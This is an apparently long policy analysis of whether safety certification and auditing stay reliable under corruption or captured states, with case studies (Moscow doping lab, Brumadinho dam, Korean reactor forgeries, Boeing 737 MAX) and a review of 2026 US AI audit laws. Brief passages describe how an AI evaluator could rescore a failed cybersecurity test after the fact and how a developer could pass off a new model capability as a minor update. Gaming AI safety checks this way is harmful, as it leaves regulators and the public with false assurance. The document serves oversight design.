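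| Group | Factories | Government effectiveness | Rule of law | Freedom of association (out of 12) | Labour compliance | Health and safety compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 26 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 94% | 71% |
| Developing countries | 34 | 0.3 | –0.2 | 7.7 | 84% | 73% |
| China | 77 | 0.1 | –0.4 | 2.0 | 54% | 44% |

China and the developing group have similar World Bank scores for government effectiveness and rule of law, but Freedom House rates them very differently on freedom of association. Adjusting for the type of product, how much HP spent at the factory and how often it audited there barely changed the gap in compliance. Distelhorst and colleagues therefore think that unions and campaigning groups can partly make up for a weak state.

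Their case studies show how this might work. HP's auditors found that suppliers in Guadalajara, Mexico, were testing job applicants for pregnancy and repeatedly firing and rehiring workers to limit their benefits. The employers agreed to let a local workers' rights group, CEREAL, help settle complaints. CEREAL handled more than 4,000 complaints, usually in one to three months, while the courts took one to three years. By 2009 none of HP's Mexican suppliers was breaking HP's rules on agency workers.

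A factory in Shenzhen, China, responded to its first audit by setting up a branch of the official trade union, chaired by one of the factory's personnel managers. A year later, only three of the 16 workers the auditors interviewed knew the union existed, and the factory was underpaying overtime. Managers at Chinese suppliers also said local labour bureaus had assured them that nobody would enforce the legal limit on working hours until a factory reached nearly three times that limit. The bureaus wanted to protect jobs and orders, so no one needed to bribe them.

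China is the only country in the bottom group, so anything else unusual about it could explain its results. Singapore would have made a good test, because it has strong courts and little freedom of association (3.25 out of 12). But Distelhorst and colleagues put its eight factories in the high-income group, and the group's averages don't show how those factories did.

The most relevant finding for AI is that HP's auditors seem to have reported truthfully in China. They recorded low compliance there, and researchers who visited 45 supplier factories in seven countries found only a few cases where conditions differed from the audit reports. In factories audited by both HP and an outside firm, the average labour scores differed by no more than chance would explain. The audits in China therefore carried information, although the country lacked anyone to act on it. This counts against the strong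 version of the claim, which implies that audits in such a setting should carry little information about safety.

This only partly answers the strong version. HP employed most of the auditors and could move its orders elsewhere, so a factory had little power over the auditors. A private auditor assessing a national champion in its home country would have much more to fear. HP's remedies were also weak, since neither repeated audits nor its management training predicted better compliance. However, the worst factories received the most audits, which could have hidden some benefit.

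Foreign customers may also have some influence. Toffel and colleagues found about one fewer violation per audit for each standard deviation increase in how much people in the buyer's country cared about environmental and consumer causes. An AI developer that sells abroad might likewise respond to foreign customers when its own government is indifferent, at least on risks those customers notice.

### American inspectors abroad

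A foreign regulator has legal powers that a private auditor lacks. Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced these peer reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) (*Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015). The Act also covers foreign auditors if their clients sell shares in the United States. By the end of 2024, the PCAOB had inspected firms in 58 foreign jurisdictions, including Nigeria, Kazakhstan and India (PCAOB, 2024).

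*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares auditors the board could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated profits less. The two groups of auditors had looked alike before inspections began. The benefit appeared whether or not a place had a local audit regulator.

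Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, asked whether investors trusted the inspection results. He compared companies before and after the PCAOB found no deficiencies in their auditor's work, using other companies to control for general trends. After a clean report, companies raised additional outside finance equal to 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets.

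These effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors, so American inspectors seem to have made up for the lack of local inspections. But the effect on financing was stronger in countries with low corruption and strong rule of law, plausibly because truthful accounts are most useful to lenders who can go to court when a borrower breaks a loan agreement. Shroff found that loan contracts relied more on conditions tied to the borrower's accounts after inspections, which fits this explanation.

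Foreign inspectors may therefore compensate for weak local capacity better than for local corruption. This supports the graded version of the claim, but only moderately, because Shroff measured how much money companies raised, and lenders in corrupt countries may have held back for reasons unrelated to audit quality.

*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (Hanlon and Shroff, 2022) surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries about why oversight works. The inspectors thought that auditors respond mainly to avoid published criticism and penalties. Their optimism should be discounted somewhat because they were judging their own usefulness, but a country without a free press or working courts would clearly find it harder to use either threat.

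The World Bank is cautious about copying the American model. In *Audit Oversight to Enhance Trust and Transparency in Corporate Financial Statements* (2019), it warns that developing countries face a greater risk of "compromised" boards and advises them to assess carefully whether they are ready for public oversight of auditors. It also suggests placing the overseer within an existing regulator. That could save money, but it carries the same risk of capture as the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI.

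### How China came to admit the inspectors

Refusing American inspectors is not a sign of corruption. The board once listed more than 400 foreign companies whose auditors it could not inspect, and The Accountant reported that the European Commission, Switzerland and China had all refused access. Mondaq's *SEC staff roundtable on emerging markets* reported that France and Belgium were still closed to inspectors in July 2020. France's CPI score is about the same as that of the United States.

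China held out longest against inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Mondaq's *PCAOB designates China and Hong Kong unavailable for audit investigations* reports that the board had never managed a full inspection of an accounting firm based in mainland China. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if China kept the inspectors out. About 200 companies were at risk of removal by 2022, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

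China relented in August 2022 and accepted an agreement under which the board alone chose which firms to inspect, and its staff could see complete audit files and question the people who had worked on them (Fried and Groswald Ozery 2024). More than 30 inspectors worked in Hong Kong from September to November, CFO Dive reported. In December the board declared that it had complete access and credited the new law, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*.

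The consequences of refusing changed over two years, while China's institutions did not become noticeably cleaner, which supports the design version of the claim. A country with a large market could similarly bar a foreign AI developer from selling there unless the country's inspectors had access to the developer's records and staff.

The threat works only on companies that need the market, and companies can become less dependent on it. Newman (2024) found that a higher proportion of Chinese companies had chosen to list their shares at home since the Act passed. An AI developer could also avoid a foreign regulator if it had a large domestic market or kept its best model for its own use. Very few governments have a market large enough to pressure an American developer in this way.

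Even when a country grants inspectors access, outsiders can find that access hard to judge. In February 2026 the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), told senators that the board's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The board's chairman made a first visit to mainland China that October and watched an inspection in Shanghai. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards there.

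Those standards depend on politics in Washington as well as Beijing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes a sudden drop in the deficiencies the PCAOB reports at the four largest accounting firms, and puts the odds of such a drop arising by chance at 1 in 14,000. Better audits or gentler inspections could explain the drop. A country that relies on foreign inspectors also runs the risk that the foreign government will lose interest in strict inspection.

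### Telling corruption from poverty and incapacity

Corrupt countries tend to be poor and to have few skilled inspectors, and a study that leaves out one of these problems will blame the others for it. Suppose that failures of oversight depend on both corruption and a lack of skill, but a researcher measures only corruption. In a simple linear model, the estimated effect of corruption will be

$$\hat{b} = b + c\,d$$

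Here $b$ is the true effect of corruption, $c$ is the effect of lacking skill, and $d$ is how much the lack of skill grows with each point of corruption. If $b$ is 1, $c$ is 2 and $d$ is 0.5, the researcher will report an effect of 2, half of which is due to lack of skill.

The usual remedy is to adjust for income and other national characteristics, but it makes errors in the corruption scores more damaging. If a share $\lambda$ of the variation in the scores is real and the rest is noise, and the other characteristics predict a share $R^2$ of the variation, the study will recover only this fraction of corruption's true effect:

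$$\frac{\lambda - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

If corruption scores are 90% accurate, a study that makes no adjustments recovers 90% of corruption's effect. If the study adjusts for income, it recovers 75% when income predicts 60% of the variation in the scores, and 50% when income predicts 80%. The formula assumes that the researcher measures income perfectly, which overstates income's effect relative to corruption's.

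Adjusting for income can also remove part of corruption's effect. Corruption may help keep a country poor, and poverty may cause deaths partly through bad inspection. In *Earthquake fatalities*, Anbarci, Escaleras and Register (2005) found that low income and inequality raise the death toll, and they linked this to failures to write and enforce building codes. A comparison between two equally poor countries would miss any harm corruption did by keeping both poor.

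The factory audits have the same difficulty with press freedom. Across the audits, press freedom correlated at 0.54 with the country's income, 0.71 with membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and 0.81 with the density of international campaigning groups. The last correlation makes it very hard to distinguish a free press from an active civil society in the data, which may be why only press freedom seemed to matter.

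### Whether there is a cliff

None of these studies found a level of corruption below which oversight works and above which it fails, and most of them could not have. Toffel and colleagues used an equation in which each step up in press freedom cuts violations by the same proportion, wherever a country starts, so even an abrupt change would have looked gradual. Ambraseys and Bilham divided countries by whether they were more or less corrupt than their income would predict, so a rich country and a poor one could fall in the same group with very different levels of corruption.

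Labour compliance among HP's suppliers seems to fall roughly in proportion to freedom of association, though three country groups are too few to settle the matter. These suppliers come closest to showing a threshold, because compliance falls by 10 points from the high-income group to the developing group and then by 30 points to China. But the score for freedom of association also falls by more at the second step, by 5.7 points compared with 1.5 at the first. Compliance therefore drops by about seven points for each point of lost freedom at the first step and by about five at the second.

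Even if oversight weakens steadily with corruption across countries, it could still collapse suddenly within each one. For example, oversight in every country might collapse completely below some CPI score, with that threshold spread evenly from 20 to 60 because some countries regulate richer companies or impose smaller penalties. At a score of 50, oversight would have failed in a quarter of countries, and at 30, in three-quarters. The average across countries would fall in a straight line, although oversight would not have declined gradually in any of them.

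A better test would be to follow one inspectorate for years while its country became more corrupt. Until someone does that for a high-stakes industry, a rule such as "ignore AI safety certificates from any country that scores below 40" would have no basis in this evidence. The rule would accept certificates from China, which scores 43, and reject those from India, which scores 39, regardless of who chose and paid the auditors.

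## Case reports of failed certification

Comparisons across countries can suggest where false certificates are more common, but not how anyone comes to sign one. Inquiries, court cases and news reports describe this for a drug-testing laboratory in Moscow, a dam in Brazil, nuclear power stations in South Korea and an American airliner. These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often certification fails. But they show who chose and paid the checker, and whether a less corrupt state would have made much difference.

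### A laboratory that took orders from a ministry

The World Anti-Doping Agency, or WADA, accredits the laboratories that test athletes' urine for banned drugs. Its accredited laboratory in Moscow answered to Russia's sports ministry, which also wanted Russian athletes to win medals. In May 2016 the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, told American journalists about a state-run doping programme, and WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. McLaren (2016), in *The Independent Person Report*, described a routine that ran from late 2011 to August 2015:

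1. If a first screening suggested a banned drug, the laboratory stopped work and sent the bottle number and the athlete's sex and sport to a go-between.
2. The go-between got the athlete's name from RUSADA, Russia's anti-doping agency, and passed it to the deputy minister of sport.
3. The deputy minister replied "save" or "quarantine".
4. After a "save", the laboratory reported a negative result to WADA's database and altered its own records to match. After a "quarantine", it finished the test properly.

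McLaren counted 643 positive samples that went through this routine, which he considered a minimum because he lacked full access to Russian records. The ministry tended to save medal winners and promising athletes, but it ordered proper tests for 88% of the foreigners. A laboratory can look competent to outsiders if it reports honestly on people it has no reason to protect. An AI testing body could similarly find real faults in foreign models and miss those of a national champion, and its record would look respectable until somebody compared its results for the two groups.

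At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, foreign experts were present in the laboratory, so staff could not just enter false results. Russia's security service, the FSB, had worked out how to open the tamper-evident bottles and had frozen clean urine that selected athletes provided in advance. Staff passed the bottles through a "mouse hole" into a room outside the secure area. An FSB officer took away the sealed bottle and brought it back open, and staff replaced its contents with the clean urine. Rodchenkov added salt or water so that the density of the new urine matched the figure on the athlete's form.

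WADA had good reason to suspect the Moscow laboratory well before the Sochi Olympics. In September 2012, after a witness said that the laboratory was hiding positive results, WADA moved 67 samples to a laboratory in Lausanne. The Lausanne laboratory found signs of six steroids in a sample that Moscow had passed, and the urine did not seem to come from the same person as the urine Moscow had tested. The Moscow laboratory said that a technician had dropped the sample and substituted another. A WADA-appointed commission later found that the laboratory kept missing deadlines to correct its faults, but that there was "a distinct desire not to revoke the accreditation" before the Olympics. The Lausanne test was in effect a backcheck, and it detected the problem. WADA responded with disciplinary proceedings and demands for corrections, but it let the laboratory keep its accreditation for the Games.

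The scheme began to come to light in December 2014, when the German broadcaster ARD aired a documentary based on evidence from Russian insiders. WADA told the laboratory to keep its stored samples for collection, but Rodchenkov had staff destroy 1,417 of them by the commission's count, or about 8,000 by one of McLaren's counts. He still had 37 samples that could expose the scheme. The deputy minister promised to send in "the magicians", and the FSB had opened the bottles by the next morning.

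McLaren tested this story by having a forensic expert examine 13 of the bottles. Rodchenkov had said that one of them was never opened, but McLaren's team did not tell the expert which. The expert found scratches inside the caps of the other 12 and none in that one. DNA in three of the samples also did not match the athlete's. McLaren needed forensic evidence because the commission had found Rodchenkov's earlier explanation for destroying samples not credible.

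The two inquiries disagree about why the laboratory cheated. The commission found that Rodchenkov had asked for and accepted money to hide positive tests. McLaren, whose second report for WADA called the scheme an "institutional conspiracy", concluded that the staff were not acting for their own gain and would have lost their jobs if they had refused the ministry's orders. Both may be right, since an official can take bribes while carrying out a policy. Higher pay and tougher penalties might have reduced the bribery, but they would not have stopped the orders.

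WADA suspended the laboratory in November 2015, and it lost its accreditation the following April. Correcting its results has taken much longer. According to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers*, sports arbitrators ruled in April 2026 that four Russian rowers had used steroids in the summer of 2014. The evidence included the laboratory's data, which WADA had retrieved. Three of the rowers received backdated bans that had expired in July 2023.

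RUSADA, Russia's anti-doping agency, still did not comply with world anti-doping rules in November 2026 (Teige, 2026, *Who Checks Russia's Skiers?*). The president of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) said that trust in RUSADA remained very limited (Ушакова, 2026, *В WADA заявили о сохранении низкого доверия к антидопинговой системе России*). RUSADA's head said that WADA's auditors would not visit Russia because they feared for their safety (Lenta.ru, 2026, *WADA побоялось проводить очный аудит РУСАДА в России*).

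### A dam that passed after a new calculation

On 25 January 2019, a mining waste dam collapsed at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, killing 272 people, counting two unborn children. The dam's owner, the mining company Vale, had hired the German testing company TÜV SÜD to monitor and certify it. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable four months before the collapse, despite documented signs of structural problems, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin.

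A dam's safety factor is roughly the strength of its materials divided by the strength it needs to stay up. A dam fails when this ratio falls to one, so standards require a higher ratio. The factor depends on assumptions about how strong wet mining waste is, so an engineer can raise it by changing those assumptions without strengthening the structure. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks lawsuits against companies, says that TÜV SÜD's employees found the dam below the required factor and then used a new, faulty calculation method to declare it safe.

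An AI evaluator could do the same. Suppose a model fails a cybersecurity test if it breaks into more than 20% of the target networks, and it breaks into 26%. The evaluator could decide afterwards that some of the networks were unrealistically weak, drop them and report 18%. That might be scientifically justified, but a regulator could make such changes harder to abuse by requiring the evaluator to file the scoring rules before the test and, if it changed them, to publish the results under both the old and new rules.

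Vale chose its own certifier, which gave TÜV SÜD a commercial incentive to be lenient, like the one the Gujarat audit reforms tried to remove. But no criminal court has yet decided whether that incentive explains the certificate, and TÜV SÜD has not accepted responsibility for the collapse.

The criminal case has moved slowly. State prosecutors charged Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 people in February 2020, but courts argued until December 2022 over whether the case belonged in the state or federal system, according to ECCHR. Hearings began in February 2026 and are due to last until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury, according to Brazil's public news agency, Agência Brasil (2026). In January 2026 it listed 15 defendants: eleven former Vale directors, managers and engineers, and four TÜV SÜD employees. Agência Brasil also reported that in April a higher court reinstated the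 case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, which another court had dismissed in 2024 for lack of evidence.

In Germany, about 1,400 claimants are seeking around €600 million from TÜV SÜD, according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, which represents them. After three days of hearings in May 2026, the Munich court planned to hear technical experts and witnesses, Pogust Goodhead reported, so it had not yet decided who was liable. By comparison, a fine on Vale upheld by one of Brazil's highest courts was 86 million reais (about $17 million), according to Mining Magazine.

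### Forged papers for reactor parts

Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned company that owned South Korea's 23 nuclear reactors, relied on its suppliers for certificates showing that their parts had passed quality checks. In November 2012 the government announced that some of these certificates were fake. Eight suppliers had forged about 60 certificates for 7,682 parts delivered between 2003 and 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors*. The suppliers didn't need to bribe a checker for these certificates because they had invented them.

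Those parts were not critical to safety, but a second batch was. In April 2013 the authorities began investigating control cables after a tip-off. In an accident, the cables carry signals from systems such as cooling. Physics Today's *South Korea shuts down reactors for falsified safety certifications* (2013) reported that they had failed their safety tests but received certificates anyway. According to The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013), prosecutors charged officials at a testing company with faking tests, and officials at the state-financed company that designed the plants with taking bribes from the testers to accept substandard parts. The alleged fraud involved both the first checker and the people who should have caught its mistakes, as in the earlier model where the developer can bribe the backchecker too.

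South Korea acted quickly once it knew about the faulty parts. In May 2013 the nuclear safety commission shut down two reactors and delayed the start of two more, which left 10 of the country's 23 reactors offline for various reasons. The government warned of "unprecedented" power shortages (Park, 2013, *S. Korea halts two more reactors over faulty parts*). By October it had indicted 100 people, and six reactors were still offline (Euro Weekly News, 2013). Those indicted came from KHNP, its suppliers and the certifiers, and KHNP's former chief executive faced bribery charges (Nuclear Monitor, 2013). The regulator required KHNP to replace the cables before restarting the reactors that had been shut down over them (World Nuclear News, *Korean reactors cleared for restart*).

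Random checks might have found the forgeries years earlier. Investigators who checked 218,000 documents for eight more reactors, some still under construction, found 2,010 false ones (both figures are from World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*). If that rate of 0.9% was typical, phoning the supposed issuers of 100 randomly chosen certificates would have had a 60% chance of finding at least one forgery, and phoning 300 would have had a 94% chance. A developer or auditor that relies on subcontractors' test certificates could use the same simple check. It would have missed the cables' false certificates, because the testing company that issued them would have confirmed them.

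South Korea also brought in a foreign company, TÜV SÜD, to review the safety of all 23 reactors, five years before the company's subsidiary certified the Brumadinho dam. An outsider was a sensible choice because so many people in the industry had done business with one another. But a company that is independent in one job may not be in the next, so a government should be wary of approving an AI auditor permanently.

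### An airliner that its maker helped to certify

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

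The FAA had left much of the certification to authorized representatives, Boeing employees with permission to act on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid the people who checked its work, and they went back to being its engineers afterwards. The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting some 600,000 pages of records.

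In 2013, one representative agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016, a representative at Boeing asked about repeated activation of MCAS and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Colleagues dismissed these questions or failed to investigate them properly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

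In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the result. No rule required it to, and the committee's staff argued that one should. AI developers likewise run many more tests than outsiders see, and a duty to report bad results would help even a regulator with too few engineers to run its own tests. A developer could also copy how Boeing described MCAS, by presenting a new ability as a minor update to a model that the regulator had already approved.

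The inquiry blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, faulty assumptions, concealment and "regulatory capture". It did not attribute any of this to bribery. FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's safety experts in Boeing's favour. Although national corruption was low, 34% of the FAA safety staff who responded to a draft internal survey said that fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report safety problems.

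The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada, and it was still grounded 18 months later. Boeing said it had "learned many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The FAA's head accepted that the certification system could be improved but denied that it was broken, Good Morning America reported. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If so, even an honest certificate of compliance gave passengers little evidence that the aircraft was safe, and the rules needed changing as well as the people who applied them.

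### Preventing a false certificate and correcting one

Certification failed in the United States and South Korea even though both score far better than Russia and Brazil on corruption indices. Low corruption might still help a country find and correct false certificates sooner. The dates in the four cases give this idea some support, but less than one might expect.

| Case | Source of the failure | What exposed it | First false or mistaken approval to exposure | Exposure to first major correction |
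|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow laboratory | A state that wanted false results | Insiders, through foreign media | About 3 years | 11 months, to suspension |
| Brumadinho dam | A client's commercial pressure, as alleged | The collapse | 4 months | Too late |
| South Korean parts | Forgery by suppliers and a testing company | The 2012 disclosure, then a tip-off about the cables | Up to 9 years | About 1 month, for the cables |
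| Boeing 737 MAX | Delegation to the manufacturer | Two crashes | 20 months, to the first crash | 4½ months, to grounding |

The forgeries in South Korea went undetected the longest, so the cases don't show that less corrupt countries expose false certificates sooner. Disasters exposed the failures in Brazil and the United States, and the timing of those disasters had little to do with the courts or the press.

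Correction looks more promising. One tip-off about the cables led South Korea to shut down reactors within about a month, despite the power shortages. The Russian insiders' warnings led to nothing inside Russia, and McLaren did not try to interview people there because witnesses in the earlier inquiry had been afraid to talk. However, part of the delay in Moscow came from WADA, which is outside Russia and had its own reasons not to disrupt an Olympics.

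The two other cases count against the idea. China grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, although China is more corrupt by the usual measures. China had no domestic manufacturer at stake in this case, while the FAA was reviewing its own certification of a plane made by its country's largest aircraft maker. After Brumadinho, Brazilian prosecutors brought charges in about a year. Prosecutors in Munich had charged nobody after seven years, and in May 2026 they expected to finish investigating in late 2026 or early 2027. Germany is much less corrupt than Brazil, but the dam, most of the witnesses and the dead were in Brazil, so German prosecutors had a harder job and less public pressure to finish it.

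The cases suggest that correcting a failed certification depends mostly on whether someone willing to act on bad news also has the power to do so. Low corruption makes this more likely, but so does having a foreign regulator with no stake in the original certificate.

Speed matters because the harm from a false certificate depends on how long it stands. If an unsafe product has a chance $h$ of causing a disaster each year, and stays in use for $T$ years, the chance of at least one disaster is

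$$P = 1 - (1-h)^T$$

Suppose $h$ is 5%. Withdrawing the product after six months leaves a 2.5% chance of disaster, and withdrawing it after nine years leaves 37%. A country that falsely certifies five products in a hundred but withdraws them after six months can then expect about 0.13 disasters per hundred products, compared with 0.74 for a country that falsely certifies only two but takes nine years to withdraw them.

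How much a regulator can do about a false AI certificate depends on how the developer releases the model. If customers reach it only through the developer's own computers, a regulator can have it withdrawn within hours of learning that the certificate was false. If the developer has published the model's files, anyone may have copied them, so withdrawing the certificate does little. The same is true once someone has stolen the files. A state that is good at correcting mistakes but not at preventing them would therefore have a much stronger case for relying on its audits of models kept on the developer's computers than on its audits of models with published files.

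Four cases are too few to show how much corruption matters here, and even the direction of its effect is uncertain because of how the cases came to light. If two countries each issued ten false certificates, and the less corrupt country exposed eight while the more corrupt one exposed two, the less corrupt country would have four times as many known scandals. The delays in the table are similarly biased, because the table omits false certificates that were never exposed.

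### When the state is the audited party

South Korea's government owned the company that ran the reactors, so it was in effect checking itself. But its nuclear commission could shut the reactors down, and its prosecutors could charge the company's former head. In Russia the ministry gave the laboratory its orders and the security service helped carry them out, so an anticorruption agency would have had no honest body in the process to protect. State ownership is therefore a weaker warning sign than having no one within the state who can act against the owner.

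WADA's safeguards at Sochi made cheating harder, but still feasible for a state. With foreign experts and tamper-evident bottles in place, Russia could no longer rely on an email from the deputy minister and needed a secret store of frozen urine and a nightly FSB operation. The evidence that eventually held up was what Russian officials could not alter after the fact: samples in Lausanne, scratches visible only under a microscope, DNA, and copies of the laboratory's messages and data.

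A state might have similar reasons to protect an AI developer whose models its armed forces or intelligence agencies use. Other countries could then ask for evidence to be kept beyond that state's reach. Unlike urine samples, a frontier model's files are among the most valuable things a company owns, so few governments would let a copy go abroad. They might agree to deposit the model's digital fingerprint, which reveals nothing about how the model works. The fingerprint would help foreign inspectors detect a swapped model, but to tell whether the original tests were honest, they would need to test the model again, and the state could refuse them access. Nuclear inspectors working under treaties have faced the same difficulty for decades.

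They would also need to be willing to act on what they found. WADA could have withdrawn the Moscow laboratory's accreditation before Sochi, but it hesitated because the Olympics were approaching. An international body that certified AI testing would find it even harder to reject a state that hosted one of the few frontier developers, especially if the other members depended on that developer's models.

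## How AI audit laws choose, pay and check the auditor

No developer has yet been audited under the American AI audit laws of 2026, so nobody knows how well the laws work. But they specify who chooses the auditor, who pays, who reads the report and who can punish a false one, which shows whose honesty each law relies on.

### Illinois lets developers choose

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It makes Illinois the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. The audits apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic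 risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, has the developer choose and pay the auditor. It bars either from having a financial interest in the other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules forbid the most blatant deals, but an auditor would still have a reason to please the developer, because it would want to be hired again the next year.

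The auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier AI safety, but no official certifies them and nobody else has to confirm that they have it. Gujarat's factory audits had stricter rules even before the reform experiment, but false reports were still common.

Auditors in Illinois will have a right to see all the materials they reasonably need, unredacted. The developer may require them to read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but would make a backcheck difficult, because a second auditor might have no record of what the first one saw.

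Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer decides what to redact, on permitted grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text. Officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version, although the attorney general might obtain the rest in a lawsuit.

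Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty for a developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so a developer just large enough to need an audit would earn back its first fine in less than a day. The bill sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, though general fraud law might apply.

### Corruption in Illinois

Illinois has a long record of public corruption. Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago used US Justice Department figures to count about 1,750 federal corruption convictions between 1976 and 2018 in the district that includes Chicago, more than in any other federal district. The state total is over 2,000. Three former governors, Otto Kerner, George Ryan and Rod Blagojevich, went to prison for corruption.

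The most relevant case for AI is that of Commonwealth Edison, a regulated electricity company. In 2020 it agreed to pay $200 million after admitting that it had arranged jobs, contracts and payments for associates of Michael Madigan, the speaker of the Illinois House, to win his support for laws that affected its profits. The favours were worth about $1.3 million over eight years, an amount a frontier developer could easily afford.

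Conviction counts are a poor measure of corruption because they also depend on how hard prosecutors look for it. Illinois's count is high partly because federal prosecutors, who did not answer to the state's politicians, kept bringing cases. But the new act leaves enforcement to the state's own attorney general.

Federal prosecutors could still charge an Illinois official who took a bribe over an AI audit. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the main federal law against bribing state and local officials does not cover rewards that nobody promised in advance, so it might not cover a job first offered to an official after they made a helpful decision. Federal agencies have also lost some of their independence from the president, so Illinois cannot count on the federal help it had in the past.

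So low corruption is an assumption in Illinois, which passed the first American AI audit law, as it would be anywhere else. That doesn't mean the state's attorney general would go easy on a developer. Vietnam will provide another test. It scores well below the United States on the usual corruption indices, and, according to the law firm Cooley, its AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment.

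### California registers auditors but does not require audits

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One sets up a system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the other creates a compulsory register of auditors.

The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports. Developers do not have to use an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

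Under an early version of SB 813, a developer sued over harm caused by its AI model could have defeated the claim by showing that the model had a certificate. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence.

This change probably protects California from corrupt certification more than any of the conflict-of-interest rules do. If a certificate could defeat a billion-dollar lawsuit, a developer would have a strong incentive to buy one. Laffont and Tirole advised reducing what a firm gains from a regulator's silence, and the legislature did so, whatever its reasons. But an honest certificate is also worth less now, so fewer developers may bother to get one.

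From January 2029, the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from selling an audit of compliance with state law unless they have registered with the same agency. Auditors may not check their own work. They must keep their supporting documents for ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct. The agency can investigate complaints and can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

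The legislature weakened a rule against auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues call for a cooling-off period for this reason.

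Licensed accountants can satisfy most of the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This gives California two bodies to oversee auditors, which helps if one is captured. It also gives audit firms a reason to prefer whichever is more lenient.

California's frontier AI law, unlike Illinois's, does not require audits, as Cooley notes. For now, the state only regulates frontier audits that take place for other reasons. The auditor reports to the client and has no duty to publish.

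### A federal bill that would license auditors

The proposed FRONTIER Act would give the federal government much more control. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It is based on part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

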